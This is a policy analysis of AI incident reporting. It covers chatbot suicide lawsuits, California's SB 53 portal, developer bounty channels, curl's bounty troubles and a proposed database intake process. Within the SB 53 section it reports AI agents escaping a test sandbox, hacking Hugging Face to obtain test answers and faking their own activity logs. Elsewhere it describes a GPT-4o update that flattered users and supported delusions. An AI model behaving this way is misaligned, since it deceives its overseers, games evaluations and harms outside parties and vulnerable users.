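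Chat logs can also be used to check specific allegations. One of Tech Justice Law's new suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His lawyers allege that the chatbot led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Anyone with the transcript could repeat that count and, more importantly for the allegation, see whether Mathias or ChatGPT raised the subject first.

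In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Dupré (2026) reports that a large study of chat logs found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, including dangerous ones. Because the study started with people who had delusions, it cannot show how often chatbot users become delusional.

Transcripts can have gaps because a user may delete conversations or talk to several chatbots, and a lawyer or a company may quote only the passages that best support their side. Other lawsuit documents also need checking. The coordination petition gives the age of one man who died, Joshua Enneking, as 32 in one place and 26 in another, so an editor who matched records by age could mistake him for two people.

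Even a complete transcript does not show what caused a death. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, so one would expect long, desperate conversations before a death whether or not the chatbot contributed. OpenAI's estimates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) finds reason for both horror and hope in how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT, which has responded harmfully to some of them but might help others. Someone whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend has no reason to sue, and that conversation will probably never reach a court or an incident database. So even if the lawsuits are right about every death they describe, they would not show whether chatbots increase or reduce suicides overall.

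Answering that would require a comparison like those that tested the vaccine claims. The eight cases in the original petition all blame GPT-4o for harms that arose in or after April 2025, but this agreement proves little by itself, because lawyers choose cases that fit their theory. If GPT-4o was unusually dangerous, signs of delusion should have been more common among its users than among similar people using other models, and should have become less common when GPT-4o users switched to another model.

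OpenAI is best placed to make that comparison, because it has the conversations and knows which model produced them. The lawsuits may make some of this data public. According to the petition, the parties will likely exchange terabytes of electronic records, but there will likely also be protective orders, which could keep much of the material confidential.

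## California's public portal for AI safety incidents

Under a California law known as SB 53, the state accepts reports of AI safety incidents from the public as well as from AI developers, much as VAERS accepts reports from patients and manufacturers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. But it covers only a few kinds of incident, and the reports are confidential.

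### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law applies to "critical safety incidents" involving a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition, which National Law Review summarizes, has four parts:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
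- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that this leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm. But for the first two parts of the incident definition, a single injury is enough.

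Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the state attorney general enforces. Members of the public have no duty to report and no deadline.

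### What the portal asks for

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. Under the law's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the reporting system must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
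- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

The section does not require the reporter's name, proof of identity or the name of the model, though Cal OES can ask for more information. The section also sets no penalty for a false report. SaferProducts.gov, by comparison, requires a name, an address and a statement that the report is true.

VAERS encourages reports even from doctors who doubt that the vaccine was responsible, but California asks the reporter to explain why an event meets a legal definition, which for most kinds of incident means arguing about cause. A mother who has found a disturbing conversation on her son's phone may not know how to make that argument, but a lawyer would. She would also have no way to tell whether the model had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, since companies often keep the number of operations secret.

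Under the law, Cal OES must review reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public. It could therefore leave a public report unread, and it has no deadline for replying. This discretion would help staff handle a large number of weak reports, but they could also miss a serious one.

Reports from both groups are exempt from the California Public Records Act. Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters notes that legislators may receive redacted versions.

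### The first year

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. Its first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's list of agency reports. The best evidence so far of how the state applies the law comes from an incident that did not qualify.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, disclosed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI revealed days later that it had been testing its models' hacking skills with their safety filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. According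 to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Nobody had reported a death or injury from it. The faked logs resemble the deception in the last part of the definition, but KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Whether that exclusion covers the faked logs is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not the faking of logs. Even if it does not, the deception would be reportable only if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

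The attack also shows why a state might want reports from outsiders. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own test. A company in that position could have warned the state first, although it would not yet have known whose model was responsible or whether the developer was using it internally.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The legislature has since held another hearing, on October 27, to examine SB 53's results. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired it, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills next session, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

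### How a claimant could use the portal

Suppose a man dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and his family hires a lawyer. The lawyer could report the death to Cal OES as a loss of control that caused a death, arguing that the chatbot had encouraged suicide even though its developer had trained it not to. The lawyer could file the same report for fifty clients. The developer would probably reply that a product can give a harmful answer without being out of control. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so Cal OES would have to decide whether the term applied, if it reviewed the reports at all.

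Filing reports in bulk would achieve less in California's portal than it could in VAERS. The Geiers downloaded VAERS reports and counted them, but nobody outside government can do this with California's reports. The annual summary must be anonymized, so an expert witness could not use it to show that one company had more reports than another.

Claimants and their lawyers still have some incentives to file reports, whether or not the public can see a total. A claimant can publish a copy of a report and announce that the state has received it, which might impress a journalist who doesn't know that anyone can file one. A series of reports could also put pressure on a company. If the deaths were critical safety incidents, a large developer that knew about them and did not report them could face a penalty, so the lawyer has a reason to get the attorney general's attention. The reports might also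 reach legislators.

Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking how Cal OES handles the reports. Independent researchers can't search them for legal terms, as Goodman and Nordin did with VAERS, so only the state would know if one law firm had sent half of them. Researchers also can't find out whether the staff read the public's reports.

The exemption keeps developers' reports out of public records requests, but it does not by itself prevent a court from ordering their disclosure in a lawsuit. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep its reports brief.

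### Whether the published totals could be inflated

The annual summary must give "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so unreviewed reports should not add to the total. But the law does not specify whether an incident counts once staff have looked at a report about it, or only if they agree that it qualifies. It also doesn't specify how to count several reports of one event.

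Suppose developers report 4 qualifying incidents in a year. The public sends 50 reports, 5 of which describe other qualifying incidents. A law firm then files 450 reports that do not qualify. The staff have time to read only 100 of these 500 public reports and choose them at random.

| What the state counts | Without the firm's reports | With the firm's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 54 | 504 |
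| Reports reviewed | 54 | 104 |
| Qualifying incidents found | 9 | about 5 |

The number of reports reviewed nearly doubles, while the number of qualifying incidents found falls, because the staff can now expect to find only one of the five that the public reported. In practice, they would probably notice 450 similar reports and set most of them aside, which the law allows. But if they set aside everything that looks like a lawyer's template, they could reject genuine complaints because of their wording, as the credit bureaus did.

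*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. The choice of triage method will matter more if the state accepts more kinds of report. On November 18, 2026, the governor's office released recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. The announcement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026) does not specify which incidents the expansion would add.

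Adding cyberattacks that injure nobody would cover the Hugging Face case and give claimants in the suicide lawsuits little new to report. Adding any serious psychological harm from a chatbot would cover most of the current mental health lawsuits. The power to order a shutdown could make reports more useful to competitors and others who want to hurt a company, so the state would need to verify reports quickly.

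### The California report and its use of VAERS

The idea for the reporting system came largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Newsom requested that report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and the final version appeared in June 2025. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53's new provisions drew on the report's recommendations.

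Bommasani and colleagues cite VAERS as an existing model, along with federal systems for aircraft incidents, vehicle defects and cyberattacks. They recommend mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users, an approach SB 53 largely adopts. They also recommend starting with a narrow set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes risked "drowning signal in noise".

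The chapter on adverse event reporting does not discuss false reports or reports prompted by lawsuits. Its closest remark is that governments must weigh the reliability of reports against the cost of processing them. It treats underreporting as the main problem with reporters' behavior and cites vaccine reactions as an example. The thimerosal reports showed the opposite problem, a surge in the few categories people were arguing about.

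The advice to start narrow offers some protection against this, though its stated purpose was to make reports consistent and complete. A narrow scope also limits what the public can contribute. Bommasani and colleagues wanted users' reports because users see harms that developers miss. Few users will see the theft of a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer, and the harms they do see, such as fraud or a relative's delusions, mostly fall outside SB 53.

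### Who may report under other laws

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to report incidents. It is less clear whether the public may report under either law. New York's governor said her state's law was based on California's SB 53, and CalMatters reported in December 2025 that legislators would rewrite the New York law largely to match California's language. The rewrite could add a channel for public reports.

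The European Union's AI Act gives any person or organization the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks whether products comply with the law. An advocacy group could therefore file on its own behalf. The complaint must allege a violation of the Act, not just an injury. As in California, someone with legal advice will find this requirement easier to meet.

In June 2026, US Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333). It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up voluntary reporting and a national database of AI flaws. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) lists companies, universities, nonprofits, civil society groups and public bodies among those that might share information. It neither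 mentions nor excludes individuals. NIST would help work out the reporting procedures. A person with a complaint might also go through a nonprofit such as the Human Line Project.

The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behavior that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone suffers harm. McGregor supports starting with voluntary reports and security problems, because governments face less political resistance to collecting data on security than on harms. But a database of flaws could still attract litigants. Someone suing over a defective product has to prove a defect as well as an injury, and an entry in a federal database would look like independent evidence of the defect, even if the plaintiff's own expert had submitted it.

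## Reporting channels run by AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept reports about their own AI products. Unlike Cal OES or the AIID's editors, they can often look up the conversation a report describes. But they decide whether complaints about themselves are valid, and they publish little of what they receive.

### What people can report

The simplest channel is the feedback button inside the product. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has a thumbs-down "report issues" button, and the policy reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* also invites people to email the company about inaccurate, biased or harmful answers. The other channels are narrower:

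| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons | Users of the product | Any bad answer |
| Anthropic's forms and safety email address | Anyone | Harmful content and safety problems |
| Security bounties | Outside researchers | Flaws in the company's software and systems |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Researchers who apply | Misuse of its products that could cause real harm |
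| OpenAI's biology bounty | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Ways around the safeguards on biological risks |

Some AI developers pay bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. OpenAI says its biology program offers up to $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. Anthropic ran a similar program in 2025 that was open only to people it invited, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

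Most bounties exclude the complaints that appear in the mental health lawsuits. Anthropic's security bounty covers its code and infrastructure, and its rules direct complaints about Claude's answers to an email address. Google's program also excludes jailbreaks and what it calls alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI (2026) launched its safety bounty in March for problems that are not conventional security flaws, such as hidden text that makes an AI agent leak a user's data. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm, but only if there is a specific fix. A family whose relative developed delusions would normally have to report it through a feedback button or a form, without payment.

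The bounties also require proof. A hijacking attack must work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, and Anthropic wants a working demonstration of any security flaw. These rules keep out invented reports, but a rule like OpenAI's would also exclude rare failures, which regulators created open reporting to find. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 10,000 conversations with distressed users. Someone who tested it 100 times would have about a 1% chance of seeing the problem, yet a million such conversations would produce about 100 cases.

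None of the three companies appears to publish the complaints it receives from users. Anthropic lets researchers disclose security flaws but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the researcher Shayne Longpre says an outsider's report usually either goes to the developer by email and disappears, or goes on social media and shames the company.

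### Checking a report against the conversation

According to Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google wants people to report harmful answers through the product because the feedback tool records the user's context and the model version. If the developer has also kept the conversation, it can confirm that the account exists, the exchange took place and its own model wrote the words. VAERS staff have to request medical records to learn as much about a vaccination.

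Matching reports to conversation logs would make bulk filing much easier to detect. If 500 people sent reports based on the same template, the developer could check how many of them had a conversation that matched it, and could merge reports about the same conversation. The developer also knows how many people used each model, so it can calculate the number of reports per user. It could not tell from the conversation alone whether the chatbot caused what happened next, and courts face the same problem with these logs.

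There are several situations in which matching fails:

- **Deleted conversations.** The user may have erased the conversation, or the company may have done so under its own retention rules.
- **Someone else's account.** A mother who reports her adult son's conversations may not know his account details. The company would have to read his private messages to check her report, and could not properly tell her what it found.
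- **Another company's app.** Many apps run on a developer's model, and the app's owner may be the only one who knows who the user was.
- **Models on people's own computers.** Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, so its developer has no log at all.

Screenshots are a weak substitute because a user can edit one, or can tell a chatbot to play a villain and then crop out the instruction. The developer can check a screenshot against its log, but a journalist or an AIID editor cannot. Asking the same question from another account may not show whether the screenshot is authentic, because ChatGPT can draw on what it remembers about a user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this memory sometimes makes the chatbot more inclined to flatter.

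### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

That post explains an episode in which users' complaints were right. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and all ChatGPT users had it by the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions.

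OpenAI concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted less than a week. OpenAI says it was watching usage and internal signals "including user feedback", so complaints were not the only reason for the reversal. But its tests before the release had missed the problem. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them because the users who tried the update liked it.

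User feedback had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs up to answers that agree with them. As a result, a large volume of ratings favored the flattery that written complaints correctly identified as a problem. People who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain about it, and a company that only counted ratings would have thought the update was a success.

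Several features made these complaints unusually easy to act on. The problem began within hours of a known change, much as intussusception followed within days of a dose of RotaShield. Anyone could check it by asking ChatGPT a question. OpenAI could easily undo the change without deciding whether the flattery had injured anyone. The reports came four months before the first wrongful death suit against the company, so litigation had not prompted them. A complaint that a chatbot contributed to one man's suicide has few of these features.

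### What a reward did to curl

The best-documented case of payment distorting an open reporting channel comes from curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that it has about thirty billion installations, in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, which hosts bounty programs. It paid about $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024).

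This worked well for five years, and about one report in seven described a real security flaw. In 2025 the share fell below one in twenty. Many of the new reports were long, confidently worded and wrong. Stenberg attributed them to people who had asked an AI model to find a flaw and passed on the answer without checking it.

He tried three remedies before ending the bounty, according to the open-source news site LWN. He first added a form requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and then the admissions stopped. He also banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day, and shamed them in public, which helped somewhat. In January 2026 the project received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. The bounty ended on January 31.

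| Period | Reward | Reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | Yes | 477 in total | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | About one every two days | Below 5% |
| March to May 2026 | No | More than one a day | 15–16% |

The number of reports dropped sharply at first. But the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so Stenberg could not be sure that the lack of rewards was the reason. Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that he returned to HackerOne in March, without rewards, because GitHub lacked features he needed. The number of reports then doubled, and they were good. Nearly all of them showed signs of AI assistance, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*.

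The quality of reports improved after the payments stopped, but removing the reward may not have been the cause. AI models were also getting much better at finding flaws, and maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and dozens of other projects told Stenberg that they had noticed the same trend. The reward also can't explain the volume of reports, which was highest after the payments stopped. HackerOne's figures show that other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had no comparable surge in 2025. The reward probably attracted careless reports once AI had made them almost effortless to produce, but rewards did not have this effect everywhere.

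Some people who report flaws want recognition more than money. One person who reported a flaw in curl spent months trying to force the project to give it a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The project had fixed the flaw but thought it was too unlikely to hurt anyone to need a number. The person appealed to MITRE, which helps run the list, and MITRE sided with curl in June 2026. An incident number in an AI database could be even more valuable to someone with a lawsuit.

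True reports have made more work for curl than false ones. Its volunteers and few paid developers can dismiss a false report, but for a true one they must fix the flaw, find out which versions it affects and publish a notice. Stenberg closed the channel for all of July 2026 so that people could rest. Since October 26, curl has asked reporters to post minor and moderate flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them, according to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments*. He accepts that attackers will see these flaws sooner, and says the project saw no other way to keep up.

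By contrast, OpenAI raised its top security payout to $172,000 in November 2026 and added bonuses for high-quality reports (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The two decisions are consistent because OpenAI can pay people to read the reports, and a bonus for a reliable demonstration rewards the reporter for doing part of the checking. The proposed payment for VAERS reports is harder to design this way because doctors usually have no comparable test for whether a vaccine caused an injury.

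### Flaws that nobody has time to check

As a sender of reports, Anthropic has run into the same limit. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software, including open-source projects. By October it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck.

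By November 2, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 vulnerability candidates. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). They had examined 5,008 by August 26, so they reviewed about 20 a day between the two dates. At that pace, the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if the models found nothing new.

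Fixing flaws takes even longer. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, and that just 15 of those fixes had appeared since September. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the 5,087 flaws marked as disclosed. They are only 0.6% of all the candidates, but that comparison is unfair because developers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also disputed some of VulnCheck's interpretation, noting that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

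The high confirmation rate also depends on who confirms the reports. The curl team decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service did not describe security flaws. The service also found one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which the team confirmed within hours. A reviewer who ignored the service because the team had rejected most of its reports would have missed that flaw.

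### McGregor's argument about written records

Lawsuits may also leave the public with too few reports. McGregor's June 2026 argument that companies avoid documenting harms depends on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's relevant documents. An engineer's frank account of how a chatbot hurt someone would help prevent similar harm, but it would also help the plaintiff. The legal risk had grown that March, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while roughly 2,000 similar suits were pending. McGregor had hoped that companies would share incident data with the AIID, but after eight years few had.

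AI companies do keep some records of their models' misbehavior. In the Axios article *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved, for instance by getting around safeguards or escaping test environments. Anthropic publishes how often its models do some of these things in tests. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI was also candid about causes, including its decision to overrule its testers.

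These examples fit a narrower version of the argument, that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies less from studying their models than from connecting a model's behavior to an injured person, the connection that incident databases need. Most of the incidents in the Axios story are not known to have hurt anyone, and many are not public. OpenAI's account describes how the model behaved and mentions risks to mental health, but does not discuss any particular user who was harmed. McGregor himself notes that many companies collect complaints and bug reports without calling them harms. But privacy and unfinished investigations could also explain why companies do not report such connections, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each factor contributes.

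American law gives developers some protection. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so McGregor's suggestion that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements could keep some analysis out of court. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and a plaintiff can still demand the chatbot conversation and question the engineers. Federal courts also generally exclude evidence of a fix made after an injury when a plaintiff offers it to prove that the product was defective. This makes it legally safer to repair a chatbot, but it does not necessarily protect a memo explaining why the repair was needed. Privilege can also discourage companies from sharing their analysis with outsiders, because doing so may forfeit the protection.

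California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act override some of this reluctance by requiring developers to report certain serious incidents, whether or not a lawsuit might follow. But these laws cover few of the harms in the chatbot lawsuits, and California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, which gives a company worried about lawsuits little reason to look for incidents. Medical device makers have less choice about what to report, which is why the Essure litigation added so many events to the FDA's records. Similar litigation against a chatbot company might add almost nothing to the public record beyond the plaintiffs' complaints.

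Avoiding records also has legal risks. A user's complaint is already a written record, and a company that ignores it may look negligent. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve relevant documents. The families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting fault OpenAI for not alerting the police, and having fewer records would not obviously help the company answer them.

### Judging complaints about oneself

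Confirming a complaint may create evidence against the developer, so developers, like the credit bureaus, have a reason to reject doubtful ones. There is no comparable evidence that AI developers wrongly reject complaints, but outsiders would find little evidence of this unless the complaints were published.

The rules give the companies wide discretion. Anthropic decides "at our sole discretion" whether a reported security flaw exists. Its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* also allows it, after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. This is a sensible defense against someone who files hundreds of copied complaints, but it could also silence a persistent person who is right, and the policy describes no outside appeal.

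At curl, by contrast, Stenberg wants every report published once the team has dealt with it, including rejected ones, and outsiders can challenge the team's decisions. An AI company could not publish users' complaints as freely, because a complaint about a chatbot may contain someone's private conversations.

Longpre and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and other institutions proposed a compromise in 2025. Outsiders would report flaws on a standard form, with legal protection for good-faith testing, and a coordination center would track how developers responded. The center could notice that a company had ignored forty similar complaints, or that the same flaw affected several companies' models. It would still need the developer's logs or users' copies to learn whether the conversations described in those complaints had taken place.

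## Intake and verification steps for an open AI incident database

### What AI reporting proposals say about unreliable reports

Researchers who want the public to report AI harms expect some of the reports to be unreliable, but they rarely consider lawsuits as a reason to report. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose channels where people affected by a particular AI system can describe what went wrong. Whoever runs the channel would look for patterns in the reports and act on them, as CDC and the FDA do with VAERS. The paper gives three options for dealing with unreliable reports:

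- accept them as they come
- make assumptions about who reports, for instance that reporting rates do not differ too much between groups
- collect other information, for instance by verifying some of the reports

An analyst can build the assumption about reporting rates into a statistical test. The test might allow for one group of users being up to twice as likely to report as another, and raise an alarm only when the difference in reports is larger than that. If a law firm's campaign makes one group ten times as likely to report, the test will raise an alarm even if both groups suffered harm equally often. To correct for this, the analyst would have to know about the campaign. Verifying some of the reports would not help, since the firm's clients may all be telling the truth.

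Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may try to "game" a reporting channel, and compare this to review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product's page with hostile reviews. But they discuss lawsuits only as a use for reports. In one hypothetical example, an activist group collects complaints about a bank's loan algorithm as evidence for a discrimination case. The paper does not consider how the prospect of that case might affect who complains.

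In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting everyone else report voluntarily. They discuss companies that stay silent for fear of penalties or lawsuits, and suggest protecting those that report promptly and honestly. They do not discuss claimants or lawyers as reporters. Mandatory reporting would also produce litigation-related reports, because a company that has to report injuries may have to include those it learns about from a lawsuit, as Bayer did with Essure.

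In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) review reporting systems in nine industries and advise policymakers to decide whether litigants can obtain incident reports through the courts. They also cite a 2004 review of VAERS as evidence that letting the public report to regulators improves product safety. David and Mark Geier wrote that review, and the Institute of Medicine rejected their VAERS studies of thimerosal the same year. The claim about public reporting is reasonable, but RotaShield would have been better evidence for it.

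Strict checks can also exclude true reports, and voluntary systems already miss many incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) illustrates this with figures from New York hospitals. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state over a similar period. An open database therefore has good reason to use its checks mainly to label reports and to reject very few.

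### An intake sequence

An open AI incident database could take each report through seven steps:

1. Confirm that the reporter is reachable.
2. Ask about any legal claim, payment or representation.
3. Ask for the model, the date and the transcript.
4. Group duplicates and reports that share a template.
5. Grade the evidence.
6. Verify a random sample.
7. Publish raw reports separately from verified incidents.

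Existing databases already use most of these checks. SaferProducts.gov requires a name and address, the FDA's drug database labels lawyers' reports, and AIID editors group documents about the same event. The later steps depend on the earlier ones. Staff cannot verify a report if nobody answers their questions, and a sample drawn before they merge duplicates would be more likely to include events that several people reported.

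### Who is reporting, and why

The database sends each reporter a message and waits for a reply to confirm that the reporter is reachable. This stops automated reports from invented addresses and gives staff someone to question later. Replying takes most reporters a minute, but the requirement could exclude people without a phone or a private email account, so the database should also accept a letter, a call or a reply through a clinic or support group. A law firm can easily pass this check by having each client answer.

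In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim write that fear of exposure is a main reason people do not report incidents, but that anonymous reports can be less reliable and hard to follow up. A database can reduce both problems by asking reporters for their names and contact details and keeping these confidential.

The form should then ask four things:

- whether the reporter, or the person harmed, has made or is considering a legal claim
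- whether a lawyer represents either of them
- whether anyone asked or paid the reporter to send the report
- who wrote the text

With these answers, analysts could identify claimants whom the FDA's occupation code misses and would not have to search for legal terms the way Goodman and Nordin did. The question about payment would also reveal interests such as a competitor's.

The form should ask whether a lawyer is involved but not what the lawyer advised, which is usually confidential. An honest claimant may fear that answering yes will get the report thrown out, so the form should explain that the answer does not affect whether the database accepts the report. Staff should grade the evidence without seeing the answer. The form should also offer "prefer not to say", and analysts should count reports with that answer separately, since treating them as "no" would reward people for withholding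 the information.

Reporters can lie on the form about whether they have a legal claim, and some will hire a lawyer only after they report. Staff can ask again when they follow up, and can search public court records for the names of people in the sample. They will still miss claims that never reach a court, so the number of disclosed claims is a minimum.

### What happened, and how well the evidence supports it

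A report that "the AI" harmed someone last year gives staff almost nothing to check. If the report includes the model, the date and the conversation, staff can check whether it names the right product and ask the developer to look for a matching log. The date also shows how long the reporter waited to file, which can help staff spot a wave of reports prompted by a lawsuit.

Relatives and users of other companies' apps may not have all of these details, and some harms have no single date. Dai and colleagues give the example of a model that has spent two weeks telling someone's partner that they are a "chosen one". The form should ask for the first and last dates and accept "unknown" or "deleted" as an answer. Reports with either answer get a lower grade but stay in the database.

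Staff can request the whole conversation in the developer's export format, which is harder to crop or edit than a screenshot. People can edit those files too, so staff still need the developer's log or another independent copy to confirm what was said.

Staff should group reports by event and, separately, by wording. When a mother and a brother report the same hospitalization, staff should merge their reports into one event and keep both accounts, because each may know something the other does not. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the FAA's records and added information to another 7% that someone else had filed. When 50 people describe 50 events in the same words, staff should keep the events separate and label them as a template group.

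Software can find shared text by cutting each report into overlapping runs of, say, five words and comparing the sets of runs. For reports A and B, the usual measure is

$$J = \frac{\text{runs that appear in both A and B}}{\text{runs that appear in A or B or both}}$$

If two reports each have 100 distinct runs and share 80 of them, then *J* is 80/120, or 0.67. Reports written independently about similar events would normally score close to zero.

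Grouping adds no work for reporters, but it will place honest people who used a support group's sample letter in a template group. That label should not lower their grade, or the database would repeat the credit bureaus' mistake of rejecting complaints for their wording. The check is also easy to evade, since a language model can cheaply rewrite one letter 500 ways. Staff would then have to look for other signs, such as reports that arrive in a burst or give the same unusual details in the same order.

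Grading keeps a one-line accusation from counting as much as a documented case. A simple scale would have four grades:

| Grade | Evidence that the event happened |
|---|---|
| A | Staff have confirmed the conversation and the harm from independent records |
| B | The reporter has supplied the model, dates and full transcript, but staff have not checked them |
| C | The account is consistent and gives the model and dates, but there is no full transcript |
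| D | Key details are missing |

The grade should not cover whether the chatbot caused the harm, because a matching log and a hospital record cannot establish that. The database should record any evidence about cause in a separate field, which will be "not assessed" for most reports.

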